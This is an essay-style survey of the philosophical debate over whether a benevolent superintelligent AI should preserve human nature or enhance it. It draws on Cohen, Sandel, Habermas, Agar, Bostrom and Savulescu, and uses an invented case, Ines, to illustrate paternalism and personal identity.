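# Should a benevolent AI preserve humans as they are or transform them?

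## What the choice is, and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) act in keeping with what people intend and value. Much of its work is on how to train a system to reliably do what its makers meant. Even a perfect training method would not supply the alignment target, which is what the makers want the system to pursue. Suppose the training works and someone has built a benevolent AI, meaning one far more capable than people that reliably acts for their good, on some account of what their good is. It could presumably cure most diseases. It might also be able to make healthy people cleverer, calmer or more generous than they have ever been. Whether it should change people in these ways or leave human nature alone is a question about the alignment target.

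Making an AI safe does not settle whether it should preserve humans as they are or transform them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) describe most existing work as "negative alignment", because it trains systems to avoid harms such as weapons advice, fraud and manipulation. They report that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now refuse more than 97% of harmful requests, while the earliest refused almost none. But a list of prohibitions gives a model little guidance on how to help a person who asks for nothing harmful. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to aim at human flourishing as well, and they grant that a good life varies with culture, personal development and circumstance.

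*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its AI model, Claude, and Anthropic already uses it in training. A document like this can instruct an AI to act for people's good, but that instruction leaves open whether their good depends on their present bodies, desires and characters or could include becoming something else.

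Having the AI give people what they want solves only part of the problem, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains. When a person's preferences change because she learns a fact or thinks harder, the AI can aim at what she would want with better information. But preferences also change because she drifts, adapts to what is available to her, or deliberately takes up a new way of life. Someone who practices an art in order to appreciate it ends up with different tastes, and nothing makes the later tastes better informed than the earlier ones. In such cases, "do what she wants" does not specify which version of her the AI should serve.

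### What could change, and by what means

Cases differ in which part of a person changes and how the AI brings the change about. The examples in this table are small, and most already happen without AI.

| What changes | Giving facts | Arguing | Rearranging surroundings | Altering the brain or body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Telling a smoker her own risk | Persuading her to quit | Moving cigarettes out of sight in shops | A drug that ends the craving |
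| Intelligence | Teaching someone statistics | Picking apart his reasoning until it improves | A quiet place to study | An implant that widens memory |
| Mood | Correcting a false fear | Talking someone out of self-blame | More daylight and company | A drug that lifts a healthy person's spirits |
| Character | Showing a man how often he interrupts | Urging patience on him | Seating him among patient colleagues | Damping his irritability |
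| Values | Reporting how farm animals live | Making the case against eating meat | A canteen that serves meat only on request | Strengthening sympathy for animals |
| Body | Giving someone the results of a fitness test | Arguing for a training plan | Smaller plates in the canteen | Growth hormone for a child who already has normal levels |

Philosophers who write about improving people have mostly studied the last column. Douglas (2013), in *Enhancement, Biomedical*, contrasts biomedical enhancement with medical treatment and with improvement by other means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) is likewise limited to biological interventions, though it acknowledges that training, tools and social practices raise moral problems of their own. The other columns deserve more attention when a very capable AI is involved, because a system that knew someone well enough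 might change her deeply by choosing which true fact to mention, and when.

The column also doesn't determine how much say the person has. She may ask for a drug but not notice that somebody has rearranged the canteen.

### The case of Ines

Ines, an invented example, is forty. She has not spoken to her sister for eleven years, since a quarrel over the sale of their mother's house, and she can still recite the letter that ended it. When a friend of hers went to prison and most of his circle stopped writing, she visited him every month until his release. Her grudge and her loyalty come from the same temperament. She vividly remembers what people do to her and for her, and she acts on it years later.

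A benevolent AI might think Ines would be happier without the grudge. It could tell her that her sister spent her share of the money on their mother's debts. It could argue with her about the harm eleven years of silence have done them both. It could change her surroundings, for example by stopping her phone from showing her old photographs of the house, or by arranging for the sisters to sit at the same table at a wedding. Or it could adjust her brain so that she feels less anger about old injuries.

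The fact about the debts might end one grudge and leave Ines otherwise unchanged, but the adjustment would change her underlying temperament and might end the prison visits along with the grudge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on enhancement points out that such trade-offs are common when someone alters a single trait. Faster reflexes could help a combat pilot but lead an airline pilot to make mistakes. A drug that made people more truthful would also make them so when lying was the more virtuous choice.

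### Treatment and enhancement

Treatment restores or protects health, while enhancement raises someone's capacities or dispositions beyond what health requires. Enhancement meant to improve someone's motives or moral judgment is called moral enhancement. The same intervention can be treatment or enhancement, depending on how someone uses it. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage.

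Drawing the line in general has proved hard. One proposal counts as treatment whatever the medical profession's standards endorse. But doctors disagree about the goals of medicine, and they have a long record of expanding it to cover new problems. A firmer proposal defines treatment as restoring normal function, meaning what healthy people of the same age and sex can do. Vaccines don't fit this definition well, because they raise resistance to disease above the natural level, yet almost everyone counts them as ordinary medicine. Disability scholars add that the norm is a poor guide to how people can flourish. On a strict reading, it would require a powered wheelchair to slow down at the distance where a walker would tire. A third approach, perhaps the most common, ties treatment to a diagnosable disease or disability. This accommodates vaccines, but new diagnoses are easy to invent.

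The philosopher Daniels defends the distinction and holds that people can draw it reasonably clearly despite gray areas and hard cases. Savulescu, Sandberg and Kahane gave up the contrast with health and proposed a "welfarist" definition, on which an enhancement is any state of a person's biology or psychology that raises her chance of leading a good life in her circumstances. They hoped that a shared definition would help resolve the debate, but Hirsch (2025) observes that it does not seem to have done so. The welfarist definition is also of limited help to a benevolent AI, which would need to know what a good life is for a particular person before it could apply the definition to her.

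Whether cooling Ines's temperament counts as an enhancement depends on the definition. She has no recognized disease, and many healthy people hold grudges, so it would be an enhancement under the health-based definition. If a future manual listed "chronic resentment" as a disorder, the same adjustment would become a treatment. Under the welfarist definition, nobody can classify it before deciding whether she would live better with fewer grudges and perhaps less loyalty.

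### Paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

The condition about liberty is the hardest to apply. If a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, it is unclear whether she has limited his freedom. It is also unclear whether the wedding table limits Ines's freedom, since she could still stand up and leave. Telling her about the debts does not limit her freedom at all. Adjusting her brain while she slept would meet all three conditions on almost any reading.

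Paternalism is soft when it interferes with a choice that is uninformed or not voluntary, and hard when the choice is informed and voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge. Holding him back to find out whether he knows of the danger is soft paternalism. Continuing to hold him once he clearly knows and still means to cross is hard paternalism.

Interfering with a person's means also differs from interfering with her ends. If Ines wants to reconcile with her sister but keeps drafting letters that would drive her away, an AI that delayed the letters would be correcting her choice of means. If she instead believes that some betrayals deserve a lifetime of silence, an AI that made her more forgiving would be correcting an end. Philosophers call people who accept only interference with means weak paternalists. Moreover, if making her own decisions is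 part of a person's good, overriding her takes away some of the good the AI is trying to give her. Facts about her health and mood would then not be enough by themselves to show that she was better off overall.

### Wanting to have different wants

People also have views about their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that this distinguishes persons from other creatures. The definitions here follow Pomona College lecture notes on his paper. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have, such as wanting not to want revenge. Frankfurt gave most weight to a narrower class, second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to move one to act. A doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them has a second-order desire, but he lacks the volition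 because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

Frankfurt compared two addicts. One takes the drug but wishes that the craving did not move him. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, takes it and has no view about whether the craving should move him. On Frankfurt's account, a person has free will when she is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by, so the unwilling addict lacks it.

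Suppose Ines wants to hurt her sister but sometimes wishes she did not. An AI could bring her will into line with her second-order volition by removing the desire to hurt her sister. It could also make the two agree by convincing her that the grudge was noble, changing her second-order volition instead. One question in the lecture notes is whether it matters how someone's desires come to agree, and Frankfurt's wording suggests that it might. He wrote of a person securing the agreement herself, and of her feeling a lack of freedom if she saw that it was only luck.

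It is also doubtful whether the higher desire deserves its authority. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she did not. Many people judge that the craving is no part of her true self. Knobe then reverses the case to challenge the idea that this judgment depends on which desire is second-order. In a similar reversal of Ines's case, she longs to phone her sister and despises herself for it because her family taught her never to forgive. Few people would say that her contempt must reflect her true self. Frankfurt's own emphasis also changed. On Scanlon's reading, his later articles focus on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her desires, and come closer to an ideal of psychic health than to a test of freedom.

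### The same person, in two senses

If the AI calmed Ines's temperament, her friends might say that she had become a different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* warns against confusing that remark with a claim that she no longer exists. Numerical sameness means being one and the same individual at two times, as a woman is the child in an old school photograph, whereas similarity of character is a matter of degree. Saying that Ines is "not the person she was" assumes that the same individual existed before and after the change.

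Philosophers disagree about what makes someone numerically the same person over time. Most who have written on it since the early twentieth century appeal to some form of psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, character and intention that link a person at one time to a person at another. Others say that a person lasts as long as her body or organism does. A milder Ines would survive on either view, since she would keep her body, her memories and most of her plans. If the AI completely replaced her memories and character, she would survive on the bodily view but not on most psychological views.

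A person's view of what defines her need not match how her mind works. Ines may regard her loyalty as part of who she is and her grudges as a nuisance, even though both have the same cause.

### Four answers

Proposals for what a benevolent AI should do fall into four groups. The first is to preserve people, healing and protecting them while leaving their healthy capacities and characters alone. Almost nobody who holds this view objects to new medicine. The second is to enhance people, in the view that current human nature doesn't limit how well a life can go. The third is to follow people's idealized wishes, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes this as doing what people would agree in wanting if they knew and understood far more. The fourth is to let each person decide, so that a person keeps their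 temperament unless they ask for another.

Of these four options, preserving and enhancing are outcomes, while idealized wishes and personal choice are ways of arriving at one. Either method could produce a population much like today's or one that people today would hardly recognize.

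## The case for keeping people as they are

The strongest argument for leaving people alone comes from G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher at Oxford who worked it out shortly before he died in 2009. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias toward keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. The argument does not depend on human nature being especially good.

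Cohen argued against the view that things matter only for the value they contain, which implies that replacing a statue with a more beautiful one is always an improvement. He described two ways of valuing a thing that give someone a reason to keep it instead. In particular valuing, someone values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is. In personal valuing, she values it because of its relation to her, even if the thing itself is worth very little. *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) gives examples of both. Someone who values Michelangelo's David as a particular thing would refuse to have it broken up so that its rare material could be used for a statue of Eve, even if everyone agreed that the Eve would be finer. A bride who keeps her wedding dress would turn down a more beautiful one because hers is the dress she was married in.

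Cohen briefly applied the idea to human beings himself. He imagined a man who replaces the defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones until much of him is artificial, and he called this "ghastly". He also asked whether he would want genetic manipulation to eliminate envy. He wrote that he would not want to lose all our bad features, partly because they belong to the package that makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. For Cohen, one reason to keep human beings as they are is that they have a certain kind of value, and another is simply that "they are us".

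Cohen's view avoids a difficulty for other bioconservatives, who oppose enhancement in order to conserve humanity as it is. Evolution shaped human nature without regard to what is good, so it is hard to explain why human nature should have special authority. Pugh and colleagues point out that Cohen doesn't need to explain this, because if humans had evolved very differently, he would have wanted to keep that nature instead.

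Cohen thought that a large enough gain can outweigh the reason to conserve, although people should still regret what they have lost, and that justice always overrides it. Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes this trade-off as an inequality. Let x be the intrinsic value of an existing thing, y that of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight the existing thing gets for being the particular thing it is. Replacement is justified only if y − x > Δ(x). With invented numbers, if Ines's present temperament were worth 10 and Δ were 3, a new temperament would have to be worth more than 13.

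An AI that followed Cohen would cure Ines of cancer, since the cancer would destroy the person the AI has reason to conserve. It would not make her calmer for a modest gain in happiness. It might do so if her anger were about to ruin her life, and would then count the loyalty she lost against the change. But as Bader notes, Cohen never said how to work out Δ, so an AI could not use his rule to determine how large a gain would be enough.

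### Gifts, authorship and species

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement. He thinks people should accept some things as given, above all their children's talents, and he sees enhancement as a drive to master them. On his account, parental love involves both accepting a child and trying to improve the child for the child's own sake. An AI that took his advice could treat disease and teach, but it would not choose a child's talents in advance. Sandel would presumably also worry about the AI's power, because a system that could set everyone's temperament would have more mastery over human nature than any parent using genetic engineering, even if it used that power kindly.

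In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Jürgen Habermas argued that someone whose parents had chosen her genes might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her own life, because she cannot argue with a genetic design the way she can with her upbringing. He accepted genetic treatment of serious disease, where parents can safely assume that the future child would agree. By this standard, an AI could remove a fatal mutation from an embryo but not add a gift for music. The argument has much less force against adults who ask to change, since the request is itself one of their own choices. It still applies if an AI changes an adult's temperament without asking her.

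Nicholas Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) opposes only radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond human limits. He calls his position species-relativism. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, summarizes it as the view that people's values depend on who they are, so they have no reason to want experiences and capacities that would make them something else. Agar also expected radically enhanced beings to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. An AI that agreed with him could help Ines remember names, but it should not turn her into a being to whom sisters and prison visits meant nothing.

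Agar compared posthumans with dogs. Dogs have a far better sense of smell than humans, yet nobody thinks humans should adopt canine values, and he saw no better reason to adopt the values of beings with superior intellects. In IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who favors enhancement, agreed with Agar that a thing does not become valuable because some posthuman values it. But he thought some things could be good for people as they are now, given their present dispositions, even if people could attain them only by becoming posthuman. If so, Agar's premise that values depend on human nature is not enough to establish his conclusion.

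Pugh and colleagues note that many familiar objections to enhancement draw on religion or on ideas that began there. Religious leaders have also begun to comment on how AI affects people without any biotechnology. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, Pope Leo XIV expressed concern in January 2026 about "overly affectionate" chatbots. He argued that technology that exploits people's need for relationships can damage society as well as individuals. An AI could change what people want from one another simply by being easier company.

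### How much change Cohen's argument would stop

Pugh and colleagues do not dispute Cohen's claims about value, but they deny that those claims support a general objection to enhancement, because some enhancements preserve existing things of value. In one of their examples, Edward takes drugs that stop his aging and give him another thirty years. The drugs preserve his memory, hearing and strength, which he would have lost to aging. In another, Charles's pathological envy is damaging his marriage to Charlotte. Anger management and psychotherapy have failed, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. He gives up an existing trait to keep his marriage, which matters more to him.

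They also distinguish improving something from replacing it. Adultery hurts partly because it suggests that a spouse is replaceable, but hoping that a spouse will become less envious doesn't suggest that. Someone who loves human beings as they are can therefore want them to be better, as long as they remain the same creatures.

Keeping people as they are requires deciding which changes would leave them the same creatures. Cohen's example was All Souls, his Oxford college, which he wanted to remain what it is without staying exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues point out that electric wiring did the college no harm, whereas a glass tower in the middle of its main quad would. They call harmless changes "organic" but admit that the term is hard to define. Speed alone doesn't determine whether a change is organic, since the tower would be just as wrong if builders took a century over it. But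 they think the suddenness of a radical change can break people's sense of their own history. That is a serious constraint on a very capable AI, which might be able to alter a whole population within a few years.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow suggested that arranging for all newborns to be girls could count as an enhancement. Pugh and colleagues think Cohen's bias still gives people a reason to reject such a break with the past, even if it would lead to a better outcome.

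It is also unclear whether existence is what matters in Cohen's examples. In another version of the Michelangelo case, Pugh and colleagues suppose that he has made the Eve without destroying the David, and a moment later thinks of a still better statue that would use up the Eve. Destroying the Eve seems much less bad than destroying the David, although both exist, because the Eve has no history. Similarly, according to *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), people who judge acts purely by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by valuing historical significance. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a more psychological account, in which people become attached to the things in their lives and breaking an attachment hurts. If that pain were the only reason to preserve things, though, an AI could prevent it by loosening the attachment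 first, and few people who share Cohen's attitude would find that reassuring.

Bader finds a deeper problem, which is that a replacement also gets the extra weight once it exists. In the earlier example, a trait is worth 10 and gets 3 more for existing. Suppose two replacements are available, worth 12 and 14. Under Cohen's rule, an AI should install the trait worth 14 but not the one worth 12, because the existing trait counts for 13. But if the AI installs the trait worth 12 by mistake, that trait then counts for 15, and the AI has reason not to replace it with the one worth 14. Cohen's rule would therefore protect the result of a change that should never have happened, unless justice required a repair.

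### The reversal tests

Cohen's critics can also ask whether the preference for existing things is an error. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. The bias appears in ordinary choices. In one study, two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

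The reversal test checks for this bias. If someone thinks a safe method of raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask her whether lowering everyone's intelligence would have good ones. If she says no, she is committed to the view that intelligence is now at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Intelligence could have settled at many levels, and very few of them can be optimal, so she needs to explain why the present level is one of them. If she cannot, bias is a likely source of her opinion.

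Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations she might offer:

- **Evolution has already found the best level.** This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. It is less plausible for intelligence, because people evolved without books and at a time when a large brain was expensive to feed. Evolution also favors whatever spreads genes, which may not make anyone's life go well.
- **The transition would cost too much.** Schools would need new curricula and governments might rewrite their tax codes. But societies would pay these costs once, and the benefits would be permanent.
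- **The results are too uncertain.** They could also be much better than anyone expects. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to acquire modern intelligence could not have foreseen music or poetry. Smarter people might also be better at averting disasters.
- **Enhancement would not benefit the people who exist now.** A radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change enormously as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

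The test does not always favor change. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit, so staying at the present height is reasonable. Bostrom and Ord also think Sandel may pass the test, since he seems to believe that parents should have less control over their children's traits than they do now.

Their double reversal test is meant to be harder to rebut. In it, a chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it or find another source. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will gradually become more intelligent than they have ever been. To stay as they are, they would have to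 poison the water. Bostrom and Ord call this absurd. But leaving the water clean has the same result as giving the therapy to people who were never poisoned. Anyone who would leave the water clean therefore has a strong reason to support the therapy even without the poison. An objector can't appeal to transition costs and risks, because she already weighed them when she decided against the poison.

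The argument is convincing for modest increases in intelligence, where almost everyone agrees that a loss would be bad. It is less convincing for temperament. Suppose the chemical made people hold grudges for longer, and the therapy made them quicker to forgive. Once the chemical was gone from the water, they would be more forgiving than before and, if Ines is typical, less loyal. It would not be absurd for them to consider undoing the therapy. Bostrom and Ord also concede that the simple reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The test is therefore weakest against Agar, who objects only to large changes. Both tests concern consequences, so they don't settle whether it is wrong for an AI to impose a good change.

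### Whether the attachment is a mistake

Cohen thought the reversal test did not apply to his view, because his view was not about consequences. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, disagrees but thinks a conservative can often pass the test anyway. To pass, a conservative must give a reason to prefer the present level of intelligence, and Cohen's principle provides one. Raising or lowering intelligence might damage existing ways of life, which people have reason to preserve if they are valuable. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Nebel argues that Job can reasonably prefer the children he lost.

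Nebel also gives a case in which the status quo seems not worth preserving for its own sake. A genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right with no accidents, confusion or expense. Many people would see no reason to refuse merely because the British now drive on the left. So a defender of human nature has to name something valuable that enhancement would destroy. An AI would have to do the same, or it might preserve what oppression has done to people. Nebel discusses Amartya Sen's example of the dominated housewife who has adapted her desires to her situation. Her domination is bad, and the fact that it is the status quo does not count in its favor.

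Nebel calls his defense only a partial rescue, because the reason to conserve may be weaker than the reasons to enhance. The water-supply case suggests that it is often weaker. Someone who would not poison the water to protect existing ways of life cannot think that a small rise in intelligence threatens those ways of life much.

Experiments based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick give some idea of how strongly people are attached to the lives they already have. In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and expected most of them to refuse to plug in. Many philosophers concluded that people care about reality as well as pleasure. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the starting point by asking students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, and to choose between staying in it and going back to reality.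 When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. The share was 87% when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and still 50% when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

Dan Weijers later tried to remove the influence of familiarity on the choice. More than four in five of his participants refused Nozick's original offer. He asked others what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in such a machine and half in reality, and a slight majority chose the machine.

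The prison result is not evidence of bias, since the students had good reason to avoid prison. The Monaco result is more informative, because half the students chose the life they knew over one that was both real and luxurious. Together with Weijers's result, it suggests that some of the usual resistance to the machine is reluctance to leave a familiar life. But neither experiment can show that this reluctance is a mistake. A student who stays in the simulation for the sake of her friends there is doing what Cohen thought people should do. Bostrom and Ord similarly allow that students may simply have grown fond of their gifts in an experiment where about 90% kept whichever they had been given, a mug or a chocolate bar.

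In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen defends the bias more directly, suggesting that such innate inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. That may be true of everyday choices, but it is a weak guide to what a benevolent AI should do, because humans evolved without the option of safe enhancement.

### Agar's argument turned on machines

In *Humanity's End*, Agar criticized four advocates of enhancement, including the sociologist James Hughes. After fifteen years of disagreement, Hughes still thinks Agar was wrong about enhanced humans. Agar's argument depends on a sharp break between humans and whatever comes next, and Hughes sees none. Eyeglasses, vaccines, cochlear implants and antidepressants all changed what human bodies can do, and none of them created a species with separate interests. If doctors treat a woman's dementia with a brain implant and later use gene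 therapy to slow her aging, she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Hughes argues that enhanced people will arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate.

Gradual change is less of a safeguard than Hughes suggests, since Cohen's man with the artificial parts also replaced himself bit by bit. A capable AI could also make change less gradual by compressing a century of medical progress into a much shorter time. Hughes is more convincing when he says that enhanced people would remain tied to others by family, institutions and shared vulnerability.

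Hughes now thinks Agar's argument works against machine minds, because they could differ from human minds far more than any product of mammalian evolution does, and even their makers do not fully understand them. He is responding particularly to "AI successionists", who expect AI to succeed humanity and welcome it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post by Elon Musk that many readers took as expressing this view. Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer. Hughes instead proposes what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machines. Democratic states would decide whether AI with a will of its own should emerge at all, and such systems would gain legal standing only as they earned trust.

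Agar's argument also applies to an AI that preserves people perfectly. According to Hughes, Agar held that beings far beyond human comprehension would threaten people's autonomy even if they meant well, because people would still be living under their rule. A benevolent AI could cure every disease and leave Ines's temperament exactly as it is, but she would still be living under its rule. Enhancing her might help her understand the AI, but closing the gap completely would take the kind of radical enhancement that Agar rejects.

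## The case for enhancing people, and for uplifting those who cannot ask

People who welcome radical enhancement usually start from medicine. Julian Savulescu's *New breeds of humans* (2005) argues that anyone committed to treating and preventing disease is also committed to genetic and other enhancement, to the extent that it promotes human well-being. The argument rests on beneficence, the duty to do good to others.

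The argument depends on a view of why disease is bad. Cancer would be bad for Ines because it would cause her pain and take away years she wants. If that is the whole reason to cure her, the line between sickness and health doesn't matter in itself. Suppose two of her colleagues forget most of what they read, one because of a head injury and the other because he has always had a weak memory. If a drug would improve both lives equally, there is as much reason to give it to the second colleague as to the first. A benevolent AI that accepted this would also enhance people who were already healthy.

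Savulescu, in *Genetic interventions and the ethics of enhancement of human beings*, concludes that people have the same kind of obligation to enhance themselves and their children as they have to treat disease. Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, hopes that no such obligation exists and points out how demanding it would be, since parents would have to use genetic technology to produce the best children possible. It is also doubtful that a reason to enhance people amounts to an obligation. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* quotes the philosopher Brassington, who objects that a duty to make the world better would not make everything that improves it a duty.

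The comparison with medicine also limits what an AI could do. A doctor who ought to offer a cure may not force it on a competent adult who refuses. If enhancement is like treatment, the AI ought to offer it to Ines but may not impose it. The AI may not even have a duty to offer it. According to *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, some people use the distinction between treatment and enhancement to separate what a health professional ought to provide from what she merely may provide.

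Other critics accept the duty when it comes to preventing disease but reject it for enhancement because of the risks. In The Hastings Center's *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Genetically Enhance our Children*, an opponent of Savulescu notes that some animal studies link better learning to greater sensitivity to pain. Such a risk may be worth taking to prevent a grave illness but not to raise a healthy child's IQ. This objection would be much weaker if an AI could make the change safely.

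The philosopher John Harris, who also defends a duty to enhance, answered Habermas in New Humanist's *Getting better all the time*. Habermas feared that designed children would live under somebody else's will. Harris replied that withholding a benefit also imposes somebody's will, and he asked whether people who missed out on genetic protection from cancer and heart disease wouldn't feel wronged. They might, but Habermas already accepted genetic treatment of serious disease, so Harris needs a case in which someone could plausibly complain about lacking something like a gift for music.

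### Bostrom's three capacities

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one of three general capacities far above the level that any present human could reach without new technology. The first, healthspan, is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. The second, cognition, covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as appreciating music or humor. The third, emotion, is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. By this definition, a woman who was still vigorous at 170 would be posthuman even if she was ordinary in every other way.

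Bostrom claims that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be good for most people now alive to become posthuman in one of those ways. He thinks this is a modest extension of what people already value, and most of his evidence is about what they already want.

The evidence is best for healthspan. In one survey, only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But when the same survey asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64% said yes. Bostrom suspects that the first answer was a socially approved pose and the second question felt more like a real choice. The second question may also have made people picture a healthier old age. He puts more weight on the judgment of the old. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining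 time for excellent health. The people who spoke for them expected them to give up much more. Bostrom compares this with paraplegia, which many able-bodied people think would make life not worth living, though most people who have it disagree.

His argument about cognition has the same form. A millionaire gets little from another $100, but people with a gift for music or mathematics seem at least as eager to improve as people without one. If each gain is still worth having at the top of the human range, it would be odd for further gains to become worthless just above it. Bostrom admits that he is relying on anecdote, and that some people may have become gifted only because they wanted it so much to begin with. The case for enhancing emotion is even harder to make, because people disagree about which temperaments are better. He suggests that adults may be unable to see the appeal of some posthuman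 emotions, just as a child can't see the appeal of romantic love.

Bostrom also argues from the number of possible ways to live. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley, until a sage climbs the ridge and reports plains, forests and a sea. The villagers have good reason to think that so much land contains something valuable. Posthumans could likewise live in far more ways than humans can, so it would be surprising if humans already had access to all the best ones. Bostrom agrees that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The argument therefore supports exploring posthuman lives but doesn't show that everyone should become posthuman.

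### Valuing what one cannot imagine

Bostrom replied to Agar that things only posthumans could attain might still be good for people as they are now. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) explains how, using a theory from the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's account, a person's values are whatever she would wish to desire if she were "perfectly acquainted" with it and had thought about it as clearly as she could. A posthuman state could therefore already be among her values, even if she does not want it and cannot imagine it. Transhumanists, who favor using technology to go beyond human limits, would then be helping people realize their own ideals.

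The difficulty is that Ines probably could not become "perfectly acquainted" with a posthuman life without changing a great deal, and the dispositions that then led her to approve of it might no longer be hers. Bostrom himself calls his case defeasible. The people now best placed to judge enhancements are not perfectly rational or perfectly informed, and they might change their minds if they were.

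Her discomfort at the prospect would not settle the matter either, since a bad future would make present people uncomfortable and a good one might too. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that a good future would make them uncomfortable because it was better.

### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom sorts objections to becoming posthuman into five levels: that it is impossible, that it is too risky or costly, that it would be bad for society, that posthuman lives would be worse, and that such lives might be good but not good for us. He answers only the last two, and says people would have to weigh the others before deciding what to do.

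Bostrom also sets out conditions that make it easiest to believe a person would survive the change. She gains capacities without losing old ones, and she still uses the old ones from time to time. The change is gradual, and she freely and competently chooses each step. She keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships, and the change fits the story she tells about her life. Bostrom does not require every condition, and he thinks nobody should hold technology to a stricter standard than migration or religious conversion. Still, if an AI made Ines brilliant overnight without asking her, the change would fail at least two of these conditions.

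Some people have good reason to refuse enhancement. Bostrom's example is Mr. Bloggs, who is so devoted to his wife that he would never act against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he stay human. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him overall, even if it made him wiser and healthier. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom calls it morally unacceptable for anybody to impose a single standard of improvement. He cites the record of eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism as reasons to distrust central plans to create better people. He also rejects replacing the present population with new people, even painlessly, because "human beings are not disposable". So his position gives an AI strong reasons to make enhancement available to everyone quickly, but none to enhance people who decline.

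### Why upgrades can fail

Yudkowsky also favors making people smarter, but he has warned that this can't be done by simply turning up one feature of the brain. One of his examples is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of strangers. Many speak early and in complex sentences, yet some never learn basic arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposed that the back of the cortex is smaller in these children while the frontal lobes are of normal size, so frontal signals dominate the rest of the brain. If Deacon is right, enlarging the frontal cortex would also upset the balance between brain regions, even though it looks like an obvious way to enhance people because the frontal cortex grew during the evolution from apes to humans.

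The general point mostly holds even if Deacon's account is wrong. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so improving one can break something elsewhere. Even if the first change succeeds, it may leave the brain less able to tolerate the next. Some failures would also be hard to see, since someone who altered herself repeatedly might not notice her goals shifting a little each time.

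Yudkowsky concluded that people should not attempt this unaided if they can avoid it. A sufficiently capable AI could trace what depends on each part of a mind, adjust everything together, and make the changes gradually enough that the person remains the same person. A benevolent AI might therefore remove the main practical objection to enhancement. But people would have to rely on the AI's judgment about their own minds, since they could not check its work.

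In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) offer a way to sort promising changes from dangerous ones. Unlike the reversal test, which challenges people who oppose a change, their method asks those who propose it to explain why humans have not already evolved that way if it would be an improvement. They think there are three kinds of good answer.

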